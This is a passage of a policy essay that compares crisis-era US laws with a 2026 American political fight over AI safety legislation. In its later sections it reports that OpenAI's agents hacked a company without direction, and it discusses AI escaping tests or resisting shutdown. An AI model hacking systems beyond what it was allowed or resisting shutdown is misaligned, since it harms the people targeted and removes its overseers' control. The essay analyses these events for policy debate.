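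The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional, so Congress now needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short. The requirement to renew emergencies every year hasn't been much of a limit either. Every president since Jimmy Carter has renewed the emergency that Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

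The Defense Production Act of 1950 is easier to use, because most of its powers don't require a declared emergency. The president has to find that an action serves the national defence, which the act defines broadly enough to include energy and critical infrastructure. That breadth lets presidents with opposite aims use the act. Biden used it to make AI companies report their safety tests, and Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use.

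Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told business leaders at Davos that he would use emergency declarations to get power plants for AI built quickly. In February Democratic senators tried to end the emergency but lost the vote 52 to 47. In April the Interior Department said that environmental reviews that could take two years would now take about 28 days.

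In May the energy secretary ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open, days before it was due to close, and he kept renewing the 90-day order. He acted under a 1935 electricity law that lets the Energy Department decide for itself whether an emergency exists, so he didn't strictly need Trump's emergency declaration. Officials have cited demand from data centres as a reason to keep old plants running.

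That demand is real. A grid operator that runs short of power has to act within minutes, but Congress has time to debate a shortage that officials expect to build up over several years. Trump's order left wind and solar power out of its definition of energy, although developers can often build solar farms faster than gas plants. If speed had been his only aim, he would probably have included wind and solar.

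### The ratchet effect

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but stay larger than they would have been without it. This is called the ratchet effect, and it applies to powers as well as spending. Econlib's *Government Growth* says that most of the American government's wartime expansion ended with the wars, but that wartime powers tended to remain in statutes, court rulings and administrative decisions. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

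Higgs did not think that a crisis alone would cause this. According to the F. A. Hayek Program, an economics programme at George Mason University, he argued that the ideas people hold before an emergency can either check the government or encourage it to expand. People may then get used to the new powers, while officials and companies lobby to keep the programmes that benefit them.

A ratchet is hard to measure because governments also grow in quiet times. Suppose an agency spends $10 billion a year before a crisis, $30 billion at its height and $14 billion six years after the crisis began. The extra $4 billion might not be a ratchet, because if the agency's budget had already been growing by 6% a year, it would have reached about $14 billion without any crisis.

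Some statistical evidence supports Higgs. *Crises and government* (2018) finds that countries that suffer a currency crisis tend to have larger governments five years later, and that the increase is bigger after ten years. This is consistent with a lasting effect, although a currency crisis is very different from a terrorist attack or an AI accident.

More recent work also supports the idea, but much of it comes from people who share Higgs's distrust of government. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces a set of articles on the ratchet effect in the Independent Review, a journal that Higgs helped to found. In the same issue, *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) reviews evidence for the effect and discusses how institutions influence it. Critics argue that Higgs gave too little weight to other explanations, such as the possibility that voters kept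 pensions or bank insurance simply because they wanted them.

### Treating dissent as disloyalty

In December 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft told senators that people who warned of "phantoms of lost liberty" were helping terrorists. He didn't prosecute anyone for such warnings, but a politician who expects to be accused of helping terrorists may keep quiet. If a rally in the president's approval depends on the opposition's silence, the accusation can prolong it. The president's high approval then makes criticism even riskier.

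Dissent doesn't always deserve a hearing in secret work, and some people who oppose a weapons programme are spies. Officials need to be able to remove spies without also removing advisers who merely disagree, which is much harder when the same officials are promoting the disputed policy.

### The PATRIOT Act, 2001

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after al-Qaeda's attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The House Judiciary Committee had approved an earlier version 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it with a different text on the day of the House vote. The Senate passed its bill on 11 October, and the House passed its own the next day. The two chambers then "informally resolved" their differences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism* (2001). The final votes were 357 to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate, according to Schlager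 Group's *USA PATRIOT Act*. Russ Feingold, a Democrat from Wisconsin, was the only senator to vote no.

The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Legislation* (2001) lists the new powers. Investigators could search a home secretly and tell the owner later, and keep wiretapping an intelligence target who switched telephones. The attorney general could jail foreigners suspected of terrorism for up to a week before starting to prosecute or deport them. Section 215 let investigators get secret court orders for business records and other "tangible" items.

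Members of the House had insisted on a sunset clause, under which most of the surveillance powers would expire at the end of 2005. But Doyle (2005) explains in *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* that the clause had a large exception, which let officials keep using the powers in foreign intelligence investigations that had begun before the deadline. Officials could therefore have used them for years in an investigation opened in December 2005.

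Congress made most of the USA PATRIOT Act's temporary powers permanent. Both chambers had passed bills to do so by the summer of 2005, according to Doyle's *USA PATRIOT Act* (2005). Senators held up the combined bill in December. When it returned with a few changes, one opponent said no amount of "cosmetics" would improve it (Congressional Record, 16 February 2006). Congress passed it in March. When the remaining temporary powers came up for renewal in February 2011, the Senate set aside 30 minutes for debate.

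From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use Section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' telephone calls, including the numbers and times but not the conversations. The agency had been collecting these records since October 2001 on Bush's orders alone, so the statute gave a legal basis to a programme already under way. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when the agency contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order. In 2014 a federal privacy board reported finding no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

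A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. Congress banned bulk collection the next month, just after the section expired. The last temporary powers lapsed in 2020, while the permanent ones remain. The sunset clause eventually helped, because opponents could block renewal until they got the ban. But it had achieved little in the previous nine years, when most people did not know what Congress was renewing.

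### Civilian control of atomic energy, 1945–46

Congress took much longer to legislate on the atomic bomb. On 3 October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, the chairman of the House Military Affairs Committee and a senior senator introduced the May–Johnson bill. It would have given a part-time commission sweeping control of atomic research and allowed military officers to run its daily work. Scientists who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years. President Harry Truman asked Congress to pass it quickly, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and the House committee held its hearing six days later.

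Many of the scientists who had built the bomb objected to the bill. They wanted civilians in charge, fewer limits on research and international control of atomic weapons. By the end of October, the Manhattan Project's four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*). But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, supported the bill with some misgivings, and his colleagues there argued about it for weeks.

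Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with five full-time civilian commissioners. The Senate passed an amended version by voice vote on 1 June 1946, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes nearly a year of drafts and negotiation.

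A spy scandal changed McMahon's bill partway through its passage. In February 1946 Americans learned that a Soviet embassy clerk in Canada had defected and exposed a spy ring. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told senators that a British physicist had passed atomic information to the Soviet Union. Senators then rewrote the bill's section on the "dissemination" of information as one on "control". The new section made all information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thought of it, even if that person had never worked for the government.

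Civilians still control nuclear weapons development, although Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s after critics complained that it was too lenient with the industry it both regulated and promoted. The secrecy rule is also still in force. In 1979 the government used it to delay a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb for several months, though the writer had put the article together from public sources.

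### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1954

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American officials wanted a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October the committee recommended against the programme, partly on moral grounds and partly because nobody had a workable design. Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later.

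In November 1953, at the height of the American hunt for communists, a former congressional aide wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance, which he needed to advise the government on secret work. It charged him with having had communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, and also with opposing the hydrogen bomb.

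A three-man panel heard the case in private from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Oppenheimer's lawyers were not cleared to see secret evidence, and the FBI listened to his conversations with them. The panel found that he was loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed by 4 to 1 on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired.

The commission had some grounds for concern. Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend who had approached him about passing information to the Soviet Union. The commission based its final decision on his character and associations, and denied that it was punishing his advice. But it had known most of the same facts when it cleared him in 1947. He had since opposed the hydrogen bomb and made an enemy of the commission's new chairman, Lewis Strauss, so his advice probably played a part.

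The decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance stood until December 2022, 55 years after his death, when the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled it because the process had been unfair. Other scientists could see what had happened to the country's most famous weapons adviser, but nobody can know how many warnings they withheld as a result.

### The drug safety law of 1938

A crisis at a single company helped produce one of the most durable American safety laws. In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The manufacturer had dissolved a useful antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for safety, and no law required such a test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that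 it contained alcohol.

Reformers had spent years trying to replace the weak 1906 drug law. The FDA's *Part II* traces the effort to Roosevelt's election in 1932, after which officials, journalists and consumer groups pressed for stronger rules on food, drugs and cosmetics. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year battle between interest groups. The Senate had passed a version of the bill in March 1937, six months before the deaths, but the House had not passed it.

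After the poisonings, the bill's supporters added a rule requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object, usually within 60 days, the company could go ahead. Both chambers passed the bill by voice vote, and Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now routinely say regulatory laws follow tragedies. This one prompted the safety rule and put enough pressure on Congress to finish a bill it already knew well.

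The law is still the basis of American drug regulation. Congress strengthened it in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad, by also requiring companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Some people see this growth as a ratchet. The Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, drawing on a history by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, emphasises how FDA officials exploited opportunities to extend their influence. Patients can also die waiting for a good drug to be approved, so the law's survival doesn't show that Congress struck the right balance between safety and speed.

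### South Korea's AI Basic Act, 2024

South Korea passed a national AI law during a constitutional crisis much more serious than any in the United States in recent decades. On 26 November 2024, a parliamentary committee unanimously approved a bill that combined 19 earlier ones, according to the law firm Yulchon. A week later, President Yoon declared martial law. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, at first thought the video of the announcement was AI-generated, according to Town's *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations*. Soldiers entered the parliament building, but within hours the members who had got inside voted 190 to 0 to end martial law.

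Parliament impeached Yoon on 14 December. Three days later its legislation committee approved the AI bill, and on 26 December the full chamber passed it by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. The next day parliament impeached the acting president.

In *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, the law professor Kyoungjin Choi stresses the "overwhelming bipartisan support" for the act despite this turmoil. That support probably held because the parties had settled the text before martial law and members didn't need to rally behind Yoon to vote for it. They could fight over whether he should remain president and still finish a bill that both sides wanted.

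The act was also easy to support. The OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists research funding, data infrastructure and help for small companies alongside a national AI committee and a safety institute. The act requires developers to label some AI-generated content and manage the risks of certain systems, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It passed 260 to 1, and might have met more opposition if the fines had been much larger.

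The act has survived the change of government that followed Lee's election as president in June 2025. Parliament amended it that December, reorganising the presidential AI committee but leaving the disputed duties and penalties unchanged, as Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*. The act took effect in January 2026, although the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judges that the government's preparations during 2025 were insufficient. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so the act's weak enforcement has had little time to draw complaints.

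### What separates safety law from unchecked power

| Case | Time from shock to decision | Was there a text before the shock? | Vote | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATRIOT Act | 45 days | Parts of it | 357–66 and 98–1 | Most of the powers |
| Atomic Energy Act | About a year after Hiroshima | An early official draft | 265–79 and a voice vote | Civilian control and a broad secrecy rule |
| Oppenheimer | Nearly eight months after the accusation | Not a law | 2–1 and 4–1 | The decision, until 2022 |
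| Drug law | About eight months after the deaths | Most of it | Voice votes | The law, with more powers |
| AI Basic Act | 23 days after martial law | Yes | 260–1 | The law, so far |

The size of the majority doesn't show whether a law passed in a crisis is good. The PATRIOT Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both passed easily, the first because frightened legislators rallied and the second because the parties had already negotiated it. How soon the vote follows the shock can also be misleading. South Korea's parliament acted faster than Congress did in 2001, but it was finishing a bill it had begun before the crisis.

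A proposal prepared before a crisis also needs to have been debated beforehand. The Justice Department had sought some of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers before the attacks. In 1938 and 2024, though, people who disliked parts of the bills had spent months or years arguing about them in public or in committee. The bills already reflected their objections, or the people voting at least knew about them.

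The clearest difference is whether the people subject to a power can find out about it and challenge it. A company whose drug the FDA rejects knows about the decision and can go to court or complain to Congress. Someone whose phone records the National Security Agency collected could do none of this before 2013. Oppenheimer knew most of the charges against him, but his lawyers couldn't see all the evidence, and the body that accused him also made the final decision.

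The type of danger affects how much can be made public. Anyone could read about the elixir's victims and have a chemist test the medicine, while officials in 2001 had good reasons not to publish what they knew about al-Qaeda. An AI accident might fall between the two. A company could say publicly that its agents had escaped from a test but might have to withhold the method so that nobody copied it.

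Two parts of the Atomic Energy Act are useful to compare because the same Congress wrote both. Scientists and officers argued openly for months about who should control atomic energy, and the resulting provisions were fairly moderate. After a spy scare, senators rewrote the secrecy section, partly on evidence they heard in private, and produced an extraordinary restriction on speech. Although it covers only one law, this comparison is better evidence for the value of open debate than one between 1938 and 2001, because the country, the danger and the president were all different in those two years.

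Five cases can't establish a general rule, especially when people choose them for their known outcomes. These cases differ in at least four ways: how long the debate lasted, whether an agreed text existed, whether the evidence was public, and whether anyone could challenge the new power. Even if each is treated as a yes-or-no difference, there are 16 possible combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them. Four of the cases are American, and one isn't a law.

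The list also leaves out crises that produced no law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a bill to expand background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60. Someone who studied only the drug law might conclude that the deaths of children are enough to make Congress act.

The cases can still disprove some sweeping claims. South Korea's parliament passed its AI law between two impeachments, so turmoil at home doesn't always prevent agreement between parties. Congress can take back emergency powers, as it did with bulk collection after 14 years. And a disaster can lead to a lasting safety law if legislators have a better bill to vote for than what officials can write in six weeks. That gives some support to McGuire's warning that delay makes a hasty AI law more likely. A bill that fails this year may still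 be worth debating in detail, because Congress could take it up after an accident.

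## The United States from September to December 2026

When alarm about AI spread in September 2026, Congress already had a detailed safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, but neither chamber had voted on it. In July OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Then Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic because he believed it was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, called him "correct" and put the chance of a catastrophe that ends the human species above 10%, according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*

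### The calls to slow down and Trump's reply

On 10 September Obama spoke at a fundraiser with Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. He wanted AI at the centre of the party's agenda in Congress and in the campaign for the 2028 presidential nomination. He also called for "a very public conversation" about a technology that was moving fast "in private hands". Clinton proposed her AI commission the next day. The Los Angeles Times reports that she also wanted a plan to "enlist the Chinese" when China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington two weeks later. Both treated AI as an urgent security matter, but a government can hold a public debate, set up a commission and negotiate with China under its normal rules.

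Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked companies and governments to slow AI development. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, as Boak reported in *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman, Musk and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies supported the call. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and OpenAI put off selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause, but refusing to stop while competitors continue is compatible with wanting all companies to slow down together.

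Trump answered on 14 September in a series of posts. He described a conspiracy that pleased only China, called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Calling the danger a hoax is hard to reconcile with saying AI needs a guardrail, or with Trump taking credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

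Steven Cash, a former CIA officer who runs a group of former security officials, objects in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (The Steady State and Cash, 2026) that Trump treats legislators and regulators as inadequate and himself as indispensable. Cash mistakenly gives Trump's new name for AI as "superior intelligence" and relies too heavily on the word "superior". His main point still holds, because Trump did name himself, rather than a law or an agency, as the safeguard.

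The Defense Department posted a graphic on social media that promised "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about dangerous AI. The American Conservative, a right-wing magazine that is itself wary of AI, argued that the administration was testing the movement as an enemy within that it could blame for all doubts about the technology. The graphic changed no policy, but a military department had taken sides in an argument between Americans and presented one side as un-American.

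Sacks made a better argument against Amodei and Altman. If their unreleased models were frightening, he wrote, they could slow down without anyone's permission. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law to form a cartel, and of fearing lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The suspicion about a cartel is reasonable, since leading companies that agree to slow down may also be agreeing not to compete. But Sacks doesn't address their worry about slowing down alone. A law binding every developer would resolve that worry without a cartel.

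Some Republicans in Congress did not follow Trump. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic risks, including the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium, arguing that China would overtake the United States. He wanted to balance national security against "the immediate security of making sure the models are safe", using the word "security" for both sides of the dispute.

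Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But Congress went into recess without passing a safety law. Members were back only briefly before returning to the campaign trail until mid-November, as Shutt explained in *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (2026).

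That same week Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Business Times' *Why Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are agreeing on AI* takes their alliance as a sign that the debate no longer divides neatly by party. However, The American Conservative suggests that by 2028 the Republicans may have settled into promoting AI and the Democrats into opposing it. Neither Sanders nor Bannon leads a party. Their joint appearance is evidence that voters with very different politics share a fear of AI, but it is weaker evidence that 60 senators will agree on a bill.

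### The summit and the White House accord

Chinese officials did not seem pleased by American anxiety. On the day of Trump's posts, China's spy chief warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party's control of the country. This is also securitisation, with the party's rule as what must survive. The foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt efforts to govern AI globally.

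Trump and Xi met later in September. Axios reported that on the 25th the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments, with another exchange due by November. China's statement called it an AI dialogue. The agreement did not limit what either country could build. But governments set up an incident channel because they think an accident could hurt both of them. That belief is closer to Clinton's view of AI than to Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax.

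On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It provides for internal and external reviews of AI, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended this approach, saying the people at the laboratories "have to accept responsibility". He also called warnings about existential risk alarmist.

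Outside audits are also a central part of the FRONTIER Act, so the president and the bill's sponsors had moved closer on what careful companies should do, but they still disagreed about whether the law should require it. A company could leave the accord without penalty, and a future president could ignore it. The audits may also miss some dangers, because they are meant to check whether systems operate as intended. A model designed to find software flaws could pass such a check and still help criminals.

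### Two new task forces

The accord did not settle what the government itself would do. Trump assigned that question to the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and the Justice Department set up its own task force a month later.

| | Super Intelligence Force | Justice Department task force |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 4 October | 5 November |
| Leaders | Jay Clayton, director of national intelligence | Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, who report to the attorney general |
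| Task | Coordinate agencies and report within 120 days | Protect American AI from hostile states, criminal groups and fraud |
| Powers | It can recommend measures | The department's existing powers to investigate and prosecute |
| Separate budget | None announced | None announced |
| Public consultation | Promised, but without a published procedure | None announced |

Clayton's three deputies are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Trump said the group would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Officials can do this through a few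 private meetings. When the White House prepared its 2025 AI plan, it asked for written advice, and outsiders could compare the replies with the final plan.

The group's charter covers biological threats and dangers to finance, energy, transport, farming, water and emergency services. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, which relies on other outlets' accounts of the charter, says that members will consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about hacks, security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Members will also report on civil liberties and on the harm that excessive regulation could do. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and Sacks is an outside participant.

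A legal duty to report breaches would bring the administration close to Biden's policy and to part of the FRONTIER Act. However, the group's instructions are to improve the government's response using existing powers. Without a new law, Trump would probably have to base the duty on an older statute, as Biden did with the Defense Production Act. Counting from 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, four weeks after the new Congress meets. Trahan complained that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

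Clayton had already rejected a pause on 30 September, arguing that it made no sense to back away while other countries went on developing the technology. He thought existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with the harms. He compared AI with aviation, where America "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

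Clayton's comparison with aviation supports stricter rules than he proposed. American airlines can't fly a new type of passenger aircraft until a federal agency has certified its design, so its safety is assessed before it carries passengers rather than through lawsuits after a crash. His other example, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to lead, requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks. If AI developers had to meet either standard, Amodei and Trahan would have much of what they want.

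The Justice Department's task force has a narrower purpose. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its targets as "foreign state and state-sponsored actors, transnational criminal organizations" and people or companies engaged in fraud. Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would work with Clayton to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad". These stated aims cover only deliberate misuse. They leave out the accident that did most to cause the alarm, in which OpenAI's agents hacked a company in July without anyone malicious directing them. They also don't include investigating critics of AI, despite Trump's warnings to traitors and leakers.

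The Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, now also has Trump's new vocabulary in its name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, its second new name since Biden left office, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). The law firm expects the new Congress to ask how changes in the office's leadership and staff have affected its independence.

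### The November elections

Democrats took nine Senate seats from the Republicans on 3 November, their largest gain since 1958, and will hold 56 of the 100. At the start of December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three races undecided. A Minnesota race was in a recount with the Democrat ahead by 324 votes, and two Louisiana races were headed to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

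These totals count declared winners, and not every state had certified its results by 4 December. Pennsylvania's counties had certified theirs by 24 November, after audits and one recount in a state legislative race that a Democrat won by 30 votes. California's deadline was 11 December, according to The Rio Times' *What Happens Next After the US Midterms* (2026). The count was slow but orderly and mostly uneventful, which is evidence that the country's troubles had not spread to its elections.

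The evidence about AI's role in the result is mixed. In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, a widely quoted total of 56%. According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, 76% of those polled would oppose a new data centre in their community, so most of those who cared about the issue were probably against data centres. But voters were more concerned about the economy, high prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

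Local ballot measures show opposition more directly. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and voters went against the industry in all but one. Other counts differ mainly because they were made at different times. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* explains that one tracker showed 33 restrictions passed or leading late on election night, with about a dozen results still to come. Landes's figure of 33 out of roughly 45 looks like the same incomplete count. By December, Sanders was citing 46 out of 47.

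These results were lopsided partly because people organise ballot measures where opposition is already strong. Some measures were bans, while others only advised officials to act. The elections for governor are stronger evidence of public opposition. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had once promoted his state as the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he said it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who told voters that his pause existed in name only and promised a real moratorium. Democrats who campaigned against data centres also won in Ohio and Georgia.

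A pre-election poll in Wisconsin found strong opposition to data centres, but respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. One investment analyst's comment to Reuters that the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump therefore seems exaggerated. Voters who object to higher electricity bills also don't necessarily want audits of frontier models, so the new majority can claim a mandate on data centres more easily than on superintelligence.

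### The lame-duck session

Republicans keep control of both chambers until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. When the outgoing members returned in late November, they had to avoid a government shutdown on 11 December and were still working on the annual defence bill, a farm bill and a bill to speed up building permits. Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026) reproduces Politico's list of the main business, which includes no AI safety bill. The permits bill touches on AI because it would protect other electricity customers from some of the costs of supplying data centres. The Senate had voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it.

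The Nvidia scandal gave Congress a reason to act on chips. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive at one of Nvidia's customers was a Chinese intelligence asset with close ties to Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later after Trump lobbied the company's board, according to Lau and colleagues. Members of both parties then tried to add chip export limits to the defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding restrictions. Congress passes a defence bill every year, which made it a promising way to enact the limits, but in mid-November the House and Senate still had not agreed on a text.

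AI executives renewed their warnings in late November. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote on 29 November that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. The statistician Will Fithian pointed out in Common Dreams that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to.

Amodei made more specific proposals in a second essay the next day. He asked Congress to require risk assessments, put outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt any model too powerful to contain. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train the next. This would delay research as well as sales, so the argument about losing to China is stronger against the waiting period than against an audit. Amodei tried to answer that argument by supporting three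 bills to tighten export controls on chips and other advanced technology, which would slow Chinese developers while American ones waited.

He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. That is a real sacrifice when, by his account, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic's share price rose by more than 10% on the day of the essay, two weeks after the company began selling shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Investors evidently didn't think his proposals would ruin the company. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

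Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI "is a national emergency". Only a president can declare one in the legal sense, and Sanders was asking Congress to pass a drastic law through the ordinary procedure. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department for AI, and executives who broke it could go to prison for decades. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he plans to bring the bill back in January.

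The reach of his bill could depend heavily on how it defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring lists some of the bill's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a company's systems in July. If a model needs to meet only one criterion, the ban might cover products that people use now. If it has to meet all of them, a developer might avoid the ban by ensuring that its model could always be switched off.

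The firm also describes several narrower proposals that the new Congress may take up:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Make developers and operators liable when their agents hack someone |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and let the homeland security secretary order it after some catastrophes |
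| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Set up federal testing of AI models |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | Ban models that can improve themselves until safeguards are in place |

Only Hawley and Murphy's bill has main sponsors from both parties. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, but Obernolte may not support Trahan's new version. The Democrats also have to decide which committee will handle AI. Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. Before the elections, Trump said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. He later suggested he might cooperate on healthcare, so it is unclear how he would respond to an AI bill.

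### Who named which enemy, and who was persuaded

Trump and his critics both said that security was at stake, and they wanted opposite things from the government.

| Speaker | What they wanted to protect | The danger they named | What they asked for | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | America's lead | China and disloyal Americans | Trust in the president and few new rules | Threat-based, national |
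| Clinton | The public | AI that companies can't control | A commission and a plan with China | Risk-based, national |
| Amodei | Humanity and the economy | AI that escapes control | Slower development and power to halt models | Risk-based macrosecuritisation |
| Sanders | Humanity, jobs and democracy | Superintelligence and its owners | A pause and a permanent ban | Threat-based macrosecuritisation |
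| Supporters of chip limits | America's lead | China | A ban on advanced sales | Threat-based, national |

The Copenhagen School's categories fit Trump awkwardly, because the school expects a leader who names an enemy to ask for unusual powers, and he mostly asked Congress to leave companies alone. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) explains how naming an enemy is compatible with leaving companies alone. If American primacy is a matter of national security, the president can oppose slowing down as strategically dangerous. Trump also called the loss of control over AI a hoax, trying to remove that danger from security politics and put another in its place. The people he treated as a threat included those who disagreed with him about the loss of control.

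He was asking people to rally behind the executive. What he wanted required neither Democratic votes nor a budget, and he described critics as traitors. Clinton asked for cross-party consensus, and Thune's talks with Democrats were a practical attempt at it. Sanders and Bannon also wanted agreement across the parties, but on a ban that neither party's leaders had endorsed. Obama instead urged Democrats to campaign on AI. A party can legitimately do that, and it may get the issue a proper hearing, but the aim is to win an argument between the parties rather than end it. None of them was asking for a state-led programme to build superintelligence.

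It is difficult to identify an audience that Trump persuaded. Federal officials went along with him, as the new names and task forces show, but they work for him. Company leaders signed his accord but were asking for binding laws again two months later. Congress passed no safety law in these months, which suited Trump, but the short session and the coming elections could explain that even if no one believed him.

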